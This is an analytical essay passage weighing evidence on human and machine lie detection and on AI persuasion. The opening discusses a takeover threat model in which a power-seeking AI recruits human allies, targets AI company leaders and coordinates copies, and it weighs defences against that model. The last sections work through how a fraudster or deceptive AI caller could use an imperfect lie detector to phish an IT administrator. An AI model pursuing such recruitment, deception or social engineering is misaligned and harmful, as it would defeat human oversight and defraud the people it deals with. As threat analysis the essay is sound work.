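The source of an AI's influence affects which test would detect the danger. An experiment that measures how far a chatbot shifts opinions in ten minutes would miss an AI whose influence comes from a year of good advice.

Rival AIs might expose one another's lies. If the politician consulted a second AI that he trusted equally, it could point out that the think-tank report was fabricated. According to the essay, this could help, but the second AI would have to want to expose the lie and be able to see it. Even then, the politician might side with his favourite, or dismiss the dispute as one of the mistakes AIs sometimes make. The essay therefore recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government.

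These replies show only that rivalry might fail, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the AIs cooperate. If the AIs don't cooperate, the politician's six reports might come from several independent systems, and agreement among them would again be some evidence that they are right. A single dissenting report might also be enough to make him talk to the accused adviser.

### A small advantage and many allies

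*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion, because humans such as Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte have taken over countries with ordinary ones. An AI could pick a range of ambitious people, help them all, and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay answers the objection that the three men were lucky by arguing that Lenin spent years failing before war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could wait too.

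The essay admits that most people with such ambitions fail, so it suggests that the AI could back many of them. If each of 100 allies had an independent 1% chance of taking power, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. But more allies also mean more people who might talk. If each had a 2% chance of exposing the AI, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would do so. Whether the strategy works therefore depends on how societies react to exposure, which is where the friend already disagreed with the essay.

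The essay's evidence that an AI could recruit people is "AI psychosis", a loose term for people becoming deluded during long exchanges with a chatbot and acting against their own interests. The essay concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect others too. An AI that wanted power would need capable allies, and the people easiest to win over may not be very capable. One commenter has noticed that young engineers and security experts, who would be among the most useful recruits, seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to chatbots.

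The essay also suggests targeting the heads of AI companies. It argues that they would be easy to persuade because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have made. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so one such ally could be more useful than a large following. This would be a quick way to gain power if it worked, but the essay's only evidence is impressions of the people concerned.

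Other commenters doubt that AI will become much more persuasive than humans soon. Evolution may have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics, because persuading others has long helped people have children and mathematics has not. Another commenter suggests that an AI could get around this by simulating a particular person and trying arguments on the simulation until one worked. That would require a good model of the person, so it depends on how much anyone can learn about them. Another expects power to spread out if everyone has a persuasive AI, but someone replies that the owners of the most expensive machines might gain the most.

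### What the three views disagree about

The argument that a capable AI would read people and the two objections to it differ on four matters of fact:

1. **How much behaviour reveals.** If voices and faces contain little information about lies, feelings or weaknesses, that would badly damage the case for reading people and leave the trusted adviser untouched.
2. **Whether machines extract more than people do.** When people fail to spot a lie, the signs may have been absent, or the people may have missed them. Testing machines on the same recordings helps to tell these apart, although a machine's failure can't rule out a better machine.
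3. **How far persuasion gets without live signals.** Large and lasting effects from text alone would count against Mercier and in favour of those who think reading is unnecessary. Small effects that soon fade would do the reverse, at least for short conversations with strangers.
4. **How much reading adds.** Rosenberg's argument predicts that a system with a camera and microphone will persuade people better than the same system given only their words. Both objections predict little difference, one because neither version will achieve much and the other because both will.

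## How well people detect lies and how much behaviour reveals

Security researchers could exploit the flicker of a power light because they had shown that it carried the cryptographic key. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years looking for similar signals in human behaviour. Much of that work concerns lies, which are convenient to study because the experimenter knows which statements are false. It is harder to check whether a face shows what someone feels.

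In a typical experiment, researchers film people, usually students, who either tell the truth or lie about their opinions or something they have seen. Other people watch the clips and judge whether each statement is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

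Accuracy varied little between studies. Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across groups of judges, but it varied most among groups that had made few judgements, where luck matters most. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they usually also rejected more of the true statements. The groups therefore differed much more in how suspicious they were than in how well they could tell lies from the truth.

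### Why people believe what they hear

Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 57% of the statements true, although in most studies only half were true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this truth bias with his truth-default theory. He argues that people normally accept what they hear without considering whether it might be false, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a fact that doesn't fit. Accepting what people say is sensible if most people are honest most of the time.

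Nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, which makes the habit of believing people look worse than it is. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this. The average participant correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If only 5% of statements were lies, someone with that accuracy would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time.

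Experiments may also make people more suspicious than usual, because they ask participants to judge every statement. Nothing prompts the IT administrator in the invented video call to do this. Nearly all the colleagues who call her are genuine, so she may never wonder whether this one is. Levine's theory is compatible with Mercier's view that people are good at checking what others tell them, but it implies that if nothing prompts them to check, a liar can deceive them without reading their faces.

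### Professionals and exceptional judges

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors are hardly better than students at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found that people whose work involves detecting lies were right 54.5% of the time on average, against 53.3% for everyone else. When both groups judged the same statements, their accuracy did not differ significantly. The professionals were somewhat less willing to believe people, which makes them more likely to catch lies but also more likely to doubt true statements.

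A few people could still be much better than average at detecting lies. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan reported that some groups, including US Secret Service agents, did much better than chance. O'Sullivan argues in Science News' *Lie defectives* that researchers will find large differences in ability if they test the right people with the right lies. A few therapists, for example, quickly spot lies about feelings, and insightful police officers spot lies about crimes.

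*The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) reports that Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied that the high scores were a statistical fluke. If 1,000 people each judge ten clips by guessing, about 11 will get at least nine right. If those 11 take a second test by guessing again, the chance that any of them will repeat that score is about one in nine.

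Bond and DePaulo later used data from 19,801 judges to estimate how people would score on an infinitely long test, where luck would even out. They concluded that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. This makes a general talent for lie detection unlikely. It is weaker evidence against O'Sullivan's claim about specialists, because someone who could spot only one kind of lie might score about average across a mix of studies. Testing the same specialists again on new lies from their own field would settle that.

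Speakers differ much more than judges do. Some people look honest and others look shifty, whether or not they are lying. A system that sees the administrator for the first time may therefore mistake her ordinary manner for evidence of whether she is lying.

### Are the judges poor, or is the signal weak?

A machine could detect lies much better than people do if people fail because they watch for the wrong cues, but not if behaviour reveals very little.

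People have mistaken beliefs about liars. Researchers in 58 countries asked people how they can tell when someone is lying, and 64% said that liars avoid eye contact (Vrij and Fisher, 2020, *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*). *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), a review, combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between liars and truth-tellers, and found no sign that liars look away more. Fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words had no systematic link to lying either. Liars did speak in a slightly higher voice, have more dilated pupils, give fewer details and tell less plausible stories.

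But the cues that people name may not be the ones that sway them. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, examined this with the lens model, a method for studying how people use visible cues to infer something they can't observe directly. For each cue, they compared its correlation with actual lying to its correlation with judges' belief that someone was lying. If people relied on the wrong cues, the two sets of correlations would not match.

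The cues people relied on matched the actual signs of lying quite well. The number of details in a statement had a correlation of −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with being judged a liar, so people were right to suspect statements with few details. Eye contact, though widely believed to reveal lying, had a correlation of only −0.15 with their judgements. People were far more suspicious of speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and do badly mainly because the cues are weak.

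This is evidence against the idea that a more attentive observer would be able to tell when people are lying. But it covers only behaviour that researchers thought to measure, and a machine might find something they missed.

### What a weak cue is worth

In the earlier pitch example, the best rule was to classify everyone above the midpoint between the two averages as a liar. The same rule shows how accurately a perfect observer could detect lies from a cue of any size *d*, again assuming matching bell curves and equal numbers of lies and truths.

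The line is *d*/2 standard deviations above the average for true statements. A share Φ(*d*/2) of true statements falls below it, where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. The two curves have the same shape, so the rule also catches Φ(*d*/2) of the lies. The best possible accuracy is therefore Φ(*d*/2).

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Nonverbal cues to deception*, give 0.10 as the median effect size in DePaulo's review. Vrij and Fisher report effect sizes of 0.21 for pitch and 0.27 for a general impression that the speaker is tense. The correlation for the number of details corresponds to an effect size of about 0.41, ignoring its direction.

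| Cue | Effect size (*d*) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median cue in DePaulo's review | 0.10 | 52% |
| Higher pitch | 0.21 | 54% |
| Impression of being tense | 0.27 | 55% |
| Fewer details | 0.41 | 58% |
| Needed for 70% accuracy | 1.05 | 70% |
| Needed for 90% accuracy | 2.56 | 90% |

Bond and DePaulo's results fit this formula. In their data, true statements seemed more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. The formula gives an accuracy of 54.8% for that difference, and the judges averaged 54.5%. The paper also reports an effect size of about 0.40, which is respectable by the standards of social psychology, but that figure compares accuracy with the differences between judges. It shows that people as a group reliably beat chance, and it doesn't measure how reliable a single verdict is.

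An observer who combined cues would need about 110 independent ones with an effect size of 0.1 to reach 70% accuracy, or 28 with an effect size of 0.2. But if the weaker cues were correlated with each other at 0.2, as in the earlier example, no number of them would raise accuracy above 55%.

Hartwig and Bond also studied how accurately researchers can detect lies by combining the cues that real speakers show. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) puts the theoretical limit at about 70%. That is well above the 54% that human judges achieve, so a better reader could outperform them. But a formula that fits known lies usually does worse on new ones. The limit also depends on which behaviours researchers chose to code, so new measurements could raise it.

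### Some of the cues may not be real

Published studies may overstate how strongly behavioural cues are linked to lying. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) describes Timothy Luke's 2019 examination of the research. Luke found that coders had a lot of freedom in how they scored cues and that researchers often left out results that were not statistically significant. The literature also contained more significant results than its small studies should have produced. His simulations showed that the published evidence could look as it does even if every cue were useless.

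An invented example shows how this could happen. Forty teams each compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers on a cue that has nothing to do with lying. In a study this small, a difference must have a *d* of at least about 0.64 to be significant by the usual standard. By luck, about one team in 40 will find a difference that large in the expected direction. If journals publish that study and five others whose effects average zero, the published average will be at least 0.64 / 6 ≈ 0.11, which is about the size of the median cue in DePaulo's review.

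Brennen and Magnussen think researchers should give up looking for nonverbal signs of lying. Their recommendation goes further than the simulation, which shows only that these cues might be worthless. Judges did beat chance, by about the same margin in unpublished studies as in published ones, so they must have been picking up something that distinguished lies from truths.

In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who watched silent video correctly judged whether someone was lying 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for people who only heard the speaker and 54% for people who both saw and heard the speaker. Hearing the speaker may have helped because it gave people the words. In some experiments that compared these formats directly with written transcripts, people who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and did not differ significantly from those who had sound, with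 or without picture.

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, tested this again with 246 people, who judged true and invented accounts of bad experiences. Some watched a video, some heard only the sound and some read a transcript. The researchers expected video to make people less accurate, but found no significant difference.

These experiments provide the comparison needed to test the claim about live signals, at least for lies and human judges. When people already have the speaker's words, adding the face and voice makes little or no difference to how well they detect lies.

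### Watching for nerves

Liars can feel nervous without looking it. Vrij and Fisher describe experiments in which some ferry passengers smuggled an object on a crossing and others did not. The smugglers said afterwards that they had felt considerably more nervous than the others, with effect sizes of 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. But observers who watched on video thought the smugglers looked no more nervous than the others in the first experiment and less nervous in the second, where they identified smugglers correctly only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

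Vrij and Fisher suggest two reasons why liars may not look nervous. Liars don't expect people to believe them automatically, so they try to look calm, while truth-tellers make less effort. Lying also takes more thought, and people tend to move less when they are thinking hard. Truthful people can be nervous too, because they fear that nobody will believe them.

If a machine could measure exactly how nervous each passenger felt, even when smugglers hid it, the formula gives it a best accuracy of about 64% in the first experiment and 62% in the second. This assumes the passengers' own reports of nervousness are a fair guide. The reports are imprecise, so the true figures may be higher. But a better sensor would not change the fact that many honest passengers were nervous and some smugglers were not.

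Ekman's best-known idea is that a liar's real feelings show before the liar can suppress them, in facial expressions called microexpressions that last between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second. Brennen and Magnussen report a test in which people trained to spot microexpressions watched real liars who had a lot to lose. The trained people scored below chance, as did people with fake training or none.

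Vrij and Fisher also point out that there is no evidence that microexpressions distinguish liars from truth-tellers. Even a clear flash of fear could come from an honest person who was afraid of being falsely accused. This matters more for machines than the failure of training does, because a camera can catch an expression that a person misses.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) nevertheless introduced a programme based on such ideas, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques. It trained officers to watch airport passengers for possible signs of a threat, such as avoiding eye contact, covering the mouth while speaking and having a strong body odour. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence and concluded that people who judge deception from behaviour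 do no better than chance, or only slightly better. It recommended that the TSA limit the programme's funding until it could show that the signs helped identify threats.

False alarms are an especially serious problem at an airport, because almost every passenger is innocent. Even if officers judged both attackers and innocent passengers correctly 70% of the time, which is far better than the evidence suggests they can do, they would flag about 300,000 innocent people in every million and miss 30% of attackers.

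### Words, evidence and better questions

People's words reveal more about whether they are lying than their appearance does. A liar has to invent details, remember them and avoid any that an investigator could check, while someone describing a real event can report what they remember. Brennen and Magnussen's 2022 review describes a set of 28 comparisons in which truth-tellers gave more checkable details, such as which bus they had taken, than liars did. The effect was moderate, but most of the studies were small, and the researchers who proposed the idea had worked on many of those with the largest effects.

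The most widely used method of this kind is Criterion-Based Content Analysis, in which an assessor looks for features that should be more common in real memories, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. With an effect size of about 1, which corresponds to roughly 70% accuracy, assessors who set the threshold to catch 95% of lies would also call 75% of true statements lies. If they set it to accuse only 1% of truth-tellers, they would catch fewer than 9% of liars. The 70% figure may be too high, as another analysis suggests that human assessors are nearer 58% accurate.

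Interviewers can also try to make lying harder by asking for a story in reverse order, or by asking a question that a liar would not have prepared for. Cash and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave people tasks such as drawing the layout of a place they claimed to have visited, and could then classify 80% of both liars and truth-tellers correctly. In another study, experienced US police officers improved from barely above chance to about 90% accuracy after eight hours of training in how to judge statements. However, much of the evidence for the method the officers learned comes from one laboratory, and researchers disagree about whether similar methods reach 70% accuracy on average.

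Brennen and Magnussen think the best current advice is to use evidence strategically. Suppose the police have footage of a suspect's car outside a warehouse on the night of a burglary. If they show him the footage at once, he can say he stopped there to make a phone call. If they first let him describe his whole evening, and only later ask about the area around the warehouse, a guilty man has a reason to leave out that he was there. If he does, the footage contradicts his account. An innocent man has much less reason to leave it out, although he might have forgotten.

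This fits Hartwig and Bond's finding. If liars and truth-tellers behave almost alike, getting them to behave differently from each other helps more than teaching observers what to look for.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom discover lies by watching the liar. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that asked people how they had found out about a lie. They had learned of it from someone else in 32% of cases, from physical evidence in 18% and from an unprompted confession in 8%. Only about 15% of the lies were discovered at the time they were told, and about 40% took more than a week to discover.

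Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud. Among those who had nearly fallen for a fraud, 69% said they had recognised it from what they already knew, and only 8% had looked for more information. People who relied on such knowledge were less likely to become victims, and people who used other strategies, including general distrust, were more likely to. The survey can't show that distrust does harm, because people may become distrustful only when a fraud is already convincing. Still, having heard of fake login requests would probably protect the administrator better than studying the caller's face.

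The same evidence suggests how a capable AI could learn more from people. If it had someone's emails and calendar, it could compare what they said with what had happened and choose questions that exposed a contradiction. The caller could find out why the administrator is hesitating by asking what worries her. Her answer might be more useful than measurements of her pupils, and it would appear in a transcript.

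### What the experiments leave out

Critics of this research often complain that a student who lies for an experimenter has nothing to fear. DePaulo's review partly supports them, since cues were clearer when speakers were motivated to succeed or were hiding something they had done wrong. But according to Vrij and Fisher, a comparison of high-stakes and low-stakes studies found the same pattern in both; higher stakes make both liars and truth-tellers more nervous.

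Researchers have also studied police interviews with people suspected of murder, rape and arson. The suspects moved less when they were lying than when they were telling the truth, and they did not look away more. Police officers who watched the recordings thought the truthful suspects seemed more nervous. Such studies are rare because researchers have to establish independently what was true, but the existing ones give little reason to think serious lies are easy to spot.

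Experimenters usually tell participants when to lie, which removes the guilt of deciding to do it. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, say this seems to matter little. They cite a review of 11 studies in which people smiled more when nobody had authorised the lie, but no other cue changed. They are more concerned that only 9% of the studies in Bond and DePaulo's review let the judge interact with the speaker. Judges who did talk to the speaker were no better at spotting lies than onlookers, but they weren't using the kinds of questions described above.

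Behaviour may reveal a little more about lying in some cultures than in others. Li and colleagues note that 117 of the 120 studies in DePaulo's review took place in Western countries. In their own experiment, 25 of 50 Chinese participants took money from a wallet and then denied it to an interviewer in police uniform. The liars touched their own faces and bodies more often and looked away for longer, which contradicts the usual finding about gaze. This could be a real cultural difference or chance, because a small study that measures many behaviours will often find a difference in some of them.

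The most serious gap in this evidence, for the claim about AI, is that the judges were nearly always strangers to the speakers. A typical speaker appeared for 52 seconds and made one statement, so the judges could not know how that person normally talked. Rosenberg's case for live signals rests partly on systems that would have a record of this.

Knowing a speaker's normal behaviour helps people detect lies, but only slightly. In experiments that tested this directly, Bond and DePaulo found that judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who had not. Cash and colleagues showed each participant 32 statements from each of four speakers, and participants still found it hard to tell which were lies. Bond and DePaulo report that even people who have known each other for a long time score within a few points of 50%.

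A machine could use a personal record in a way that people can't, by measuring each cue precisely over months. Vrij and Fisher raise the possibility that different liars show different signs of lying. Suppose that half of people speak at a higher pitch than normal when they lie and the other half at a lower pitch, with an effect size of 1 in each direction. A study that averaged everyone together would find pitch useless, but a system that had recorded which way each person's pitch shifts would be right about 69% of the time.

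Nobody has shown that people have stable personal signs of this kind. To find them, a system would need recordings of someone's voice and would have to learn which of that person's past statements were lies. An AI assistant with access to messages and records might eventually learn this in some cases. A caller speaking to the administrator for the first time would know nothing about how she lies.

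## Whether machines detect lies better than people

Human judges distinguish lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, and an observer who made the best use of known cues might reach about 70%, so a machine could do somewhat better than people. Computer scientists have claimed higher accuracy for their detectors. *Voting-based Multimodal Automatic Deception Detection* (2023) lists results between 73% and 96% on a single collection of courtroom videos. Whether such a detector would work on the administrator in the invented video call depends on how its developers built it and what they tested it on.

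### From courtroom clips to a verdict

Rada Mihalcea and her colleagues at the University of Michigan collected 121 video clips from real trials, about half of them deceptive and the rest truthful. The clips average about 28 seconds. The speakers are defendants and witnesses, who often have far more to lose than a student in an experiment.

To build a detector from such clips, researchers label each one as a lie or the truth, then turn it into a list of numbers, called features, that describe the speaker's face, voice and words. They use most of the clips to train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns of features go with which label. They test it on the remaining clips, because a program could get every training clip right just by memorising it.

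The Michigan team coded features such as frowns and raised eyebrows by hand. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017) automated this in *Deception Detection in Videos*. Their software tracks many points from frame to frame to measure small movements, and uses these to estimate whether the speaker is frowning, turning their head or making one of three other expressions. It also measures the sound of the voice and converts the transcript into numbers that represent the meanings of the words. Separate classifiers score the movements, the expressions, the voice and the words, and a weighted average of the four scores gives the verdict.

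Different versions of the Michigan system were right between 60% and 75% of the time. People who judged the courtroom material were right 62% of the time, according to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), so some versions beat them, but not all. With only 121 clips, luck alone could easily move a score of 75% by eight percentage points in either direction. Mihalcea was pleased with 75%, but said she didn't think the system was ready for use in practice (University of Michigan, *Can an AI lie detector tell when you're fibbing?*, 2018).

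### Scoring well without detecting lies

The courtroom clips show fewer than 60 people. Wu and colleagues point out that a person often either lies in all of their clips or tells the truth in all of them. A classifier trained on a clip of a man lying can label his other clips correctly by recognising his face.

A program can score very highly by recognising speakers from its training clips. Suppose that every speaker appears in two clips and either lies in both or tells the truth in both. Researchers split the clips at random into four groups, train on three and test on the fourth. For about three-quarters of the test clips, the speaker's other clip will be among the training clips. A program that recognises faces perfectly, repeats the training label for familiar speakers and guesses for new ones will be right 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5% of the time without using any signs of lying.

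The Michigan team's test was open to this problem. They tested on one clip at a time and trained on all the others, which could include more clips of the same speaker. Wu and colleagues therefore reran the earlier method with no speaker appearing in both the training and test clips.

A classifier can also label clips correctly because of how they were filmed. *Introducing Representations of Facial Affect in Automated Multimodal Deception Detection* (2020) notes that the clips vary in lighting, camera angle and the size of the face. Some trials supplied many more clips than others. If most of the lies came from one dimly lit courtroom, a classifier could learn to associate dim lighting with lying.

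The labels are uncertain. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) explains that a guilty verdict marks a clip as deceptive, while an acquittal or exoneration marks it as truthful. But juries make mistakes, and a guilty defendant can tell the truth throughout a 28-second clip. If a jury convicted someone partly because he looked shifty, a classifier trained on the verdict would learn what makes jurors suspicious and score well for agreeing with them.

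Researchers who used these clips also disagree about which features matter. The Michigan team's software found the face most useful, while Wu and colleagues found that the voice was the best single source and the transcript the worst. If lying had one strong and consistent sign, teams using the same clips would probably have agreed on where to find it.

### New speakers and new datasets

When Wu and colleagues tested their system only on people it had never seen, it scored 0.877 on a scale where guessing would get about 0.52 and a perfect detector would get 1. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which reflects both what share of the lies a detector catches and what share of the clips it flags are lies, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. The result is good evidence that the system did more than recognise faces, but weaker evidence that it detected lies, because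 a new speaker may still appear in a courtroom from the training clips. Wu and colleagues also tried seven kinds of classifier on about 100 clips, and 0.877 was the best result.

A harder test is to use recordings from somewhere else. Miah and colleagues compared the courtroom clips with 320 laboratory clips in which 80 people described someone they liked or disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Since every speaker did both, recognising the speaker should help very little. They trained and tested systems separately on each collection, with these results:

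| System and what it received | Courtroom | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the clips, silent video only | 82% | 54% |
| Language model RoBERTa trained on the transcripts | 76% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, given transcripts and a few labelled examples | 80% | 56% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, silent video only, no training on lies | 52% | 50% |

The network given silent video scored 82% on courtroom clips and 54% on laboratory clips. Miah and colleagues think this is because the courtroom liars were unrehearsed, while people who lied on instruction could hide the signs. They may be right, but the score would also drop if the network had learned to recognise the courtroom speakers. Miah and colleagues balanced lies and truths when they divided up the clips, but that alone does not keep all of one person's clips in the same group.

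Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, tested a newer system that uses picture and sound. When they trained and tested it on the same collection, it was right 73% of the time for stories told on a game show, 63% for people describing pictures in a laboratory, and 61% for the laboratory clips in the table. When they trained it on two of these collections and tested it on the third, its average accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 53% and 54% for two earlier systems.

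That 60% is probably the fairest estimate here of how well a detector works on unfamiliar people in an unfamiliar setting. It is a little better than the human average of 54%, although that average comes from other recordings, and far below the 80% or 90% that detectors reach on courtroom clips.

Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips from the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim the same profession and only one is honest. The clips come from four countries and last less than four seconds on average. The system was correct about 63% of the time when it was trained and tested on clips from the same country, and 58% when the countries differed.

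But two-thirds of the clips are lies, so a program that labeled every clip a lie would be right 67% of the time. The system may still have learned something, because that program would also mislabel every honest person as a liar.

### General-purpose models as judges

A persuasive AI would probably be a general-purpose model with a camera and a microphone, not a specialised lie detector. Huang and colleagues showed frames from the clips to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, without training it to detect lies. It was right 66% of the time on the game show and 57% and 54% on the two laboratory collections.

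Part of the difficulty may be that these models take in too little of the video. When Miah and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT-Video describe a woman in one clip, it reported "minimal hand gestures" and a calm face, but people who had coded the same clip recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex hand movements. Another model in the study was trained on video at two frames per second, so an expression that lasts a fifth of a second has at most a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. Developers can fix this with more computing power, but the model must still interpret the expressions correctly.

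*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on Werewolf, a party game in which some players have secret roles and must mislead the rest. The rules and a record of each player's secret moves show whether a statement was a lie, so the test doesn't rely on a verdict. The models labeled each of 2,360 statements as true, false or neutral, a category for questions, guesses and opinions.

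In games between novices, GPT-4o correctly labelled 74% of statements as true, false or neutral, but most of the statements were neutral. It labelled only 28% of the true and false claims correctly, and often labelled the others neutral. Choosing among the three labels at random would be right about a third of the time. Llama 3, a smaller model from Meta, labelled 69% of the true and false claims correctly but didn't identify a single lie.

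Kang and colleagues also varied the information they gave a smaller version of GPT-4o. It judged 39% of the true and false claims correctly when it had the text of the conversation so far, but only 13% without it, which shows how much a judge can learn from what people said earlier. Adding one image barely changed its accuracy on these claims, and adding three lowered it slightly. This is not a fair test of live video, because a few still images can't show a pause or a fidget.

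The most direct comparison with human judges comes from David Markowitz and Timothy Levine, whose truth-default theory explains why people usually believe what they hear. Their paper *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. The studies varied the length of the recordings, the share of lies, whether the model had both picture and sound, and the persona it was given. They used more than 19,000 simulated judges, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

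The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and it classified 71.7% of those statements as true. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of them as lying. In one study it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 53%, which is close to human accuracy even though the model would have classified most statements as lies, whether or not they were true.

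Markowitz and Levine also tested the model on interviews in which human judges are right more than 70% of the time. When lies were about as common as they would naturally be, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. A judge who suspects nearly everyone will do badly when most people are honest. The interviews must contain useful information, or people could not judge them so well. That makes this test more informative than other experiments, in which we can't tell whether a machine missed the signs of lying or there were none to find.

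Models that judge written statements are often biased towards rating them as truthful. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged between 59% and 64% of statements truthful, while language models judged between 67% and 99% truthful, depending on the question they were given. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that models which reason step by step before answering have a weaker bias than other models, but still a stronger one than people. Some of the advanced models it tested did well on true statements and badly on lies.

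These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the low scores don't show what the best current systems can do. Markowitz limits his conclusion to the model he used. To show that newer models are much better lie detectors, researchers would need to test them on speakers and settings the models have not seen before, and report the errors on lies and truths separately.

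### Detectors that only read

Text-based detectors have some of the highest scores. Miah and colleagues trained a version of Llama on 1,600 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented by paid writers, and it classified 92% of them correctly. But the invented reviews resembled one another. When software picked out the ten reviews most similar to an invented one, about seven were also invented. A detector could therefore do well by recognising how people write when paid to praise or criticise a hotel they have never visited.

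The result for the laboratory transcripts is more convincing. RoBERTa was right 68% of the time from the words alone, while the video network was right 54% of the time with the same people. This agrees with the finding that human judges gain little or nothing from seeing a face if they already have the words. For the administrator, it suggests that a transcript of the call would be more useful than the video for detecting lies.

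Words can also mislead a detector, because people are often vague when they are telling the truth. When Miah and colleagues asked Llama to explain its verdicts on the laboratory clips, it mentioned in 16 cases that the speaker was vague. It called all 16 speakers liars, but 11 were telling the truth. One had said that her friends stopped seeing a man because of "that whole reason", without explaining the reason.

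An experiment described in PsyPost suggests that even a good detector may not help people much. Participants saw an AI's verdict on a written statement and then made the final decision. When the AI was highly accurate, involving people made the results worse, partly because they were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. The participants had nothing at stake, so they might behave differently at work. An AI caller that detected lies could act on its verdict without needing a person to accept it.

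### A lie detector for the border

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project to develop a system that would question travellers before they reached the border. Travellers would sit at home in front of a webcam and answer standard questions from an animated border guard. Software would judge from their expressions and behaviour whether the answers were true. The trial ended in 2019, according to The Star's *EU’s lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021).

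The public has learned very little about how accurate the detector was. Patrick Breyer, a digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. In 2021 a court gave him access to general discussions of how reliable and ethical such technology is, but let the EU withhold information about this detector's reliability, including its false alarms, to protect commercial interests. He appealed for full access and lost in 2023.

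Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* says that the EU's home affairs commissioner, in reply to his questions, admitted that the project had not evaluated the detector's error rate, the share of people it classed as likely liars, or whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Breyer is a critic of the project and sued over it, so his account is not neutral. He also says that the only published scientific assessments of the detector came from Manchester Metropolitan University, whose researchers had patented it and were selling it.

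The European Commission said in 2019 that a technical review had confirmed the detector's "statistical significance", which is weak evidence of accuracy. A detector that judged 1,000 statements, half of them lies, and got 55% right would do significantly better than chance but misjudge 450 statements.

A journalist from The Intercept tried the detector and received a false positive, according to the full title of Statewatch's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. One mistake isn't enough to estimate how often the detector is wrong. The people who ran the project could have measured the error rate, but they didn't if Breyer's account is right.

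### Who can live with a detector that is often wrong

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 70% of lies and 70% of truths, which is better than Huang and colleagues' system did on unfamiliar clips. If it judges 1,000 statements, 50 of which are lies, it flags 35 of the lies and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 30% of the 950 true statements, or 285. Only 35 of its 320 flags, or 11%, are correct.

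If a second test's errors were unrelated to the first's, both tests would flag about 25 lies and 86 true statements, so 22% of those double flags would be correct. In practice, a second test would probably help less than that, because a nervous, honest traveller who looks like a liar in the first test is likely to look like one in the second.

No court could accept a method that flags eight honest people for every liar it catches, but a fraudster might be happy with it. Suppose 1,000 people tell him they have no savings, 50 of them are lying, and he has time to pursue 320. He would find 35 people with savings by using the detector, compared with about 16 by picking at random. He would lose some time on the other 285 people, but he wouldn't care about the harm to them.

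Mistakes sometimes matter more to a persuader. In the invented call, the administrator might say that she can't reset the login without her manager's approval. If this is an excuse, reassuring her works better; if it is true, faking the approval does. Suppose the right response works 20% of the time and the wrong one 10%. If half of all administrators who say this are making an excuse, a caller who guesses will succeed 15% of the time, and one who follows the 70% detector will succeed 17% of the time. Over 1,000 calls, following the detector would yield about 20 more logins than guessing.

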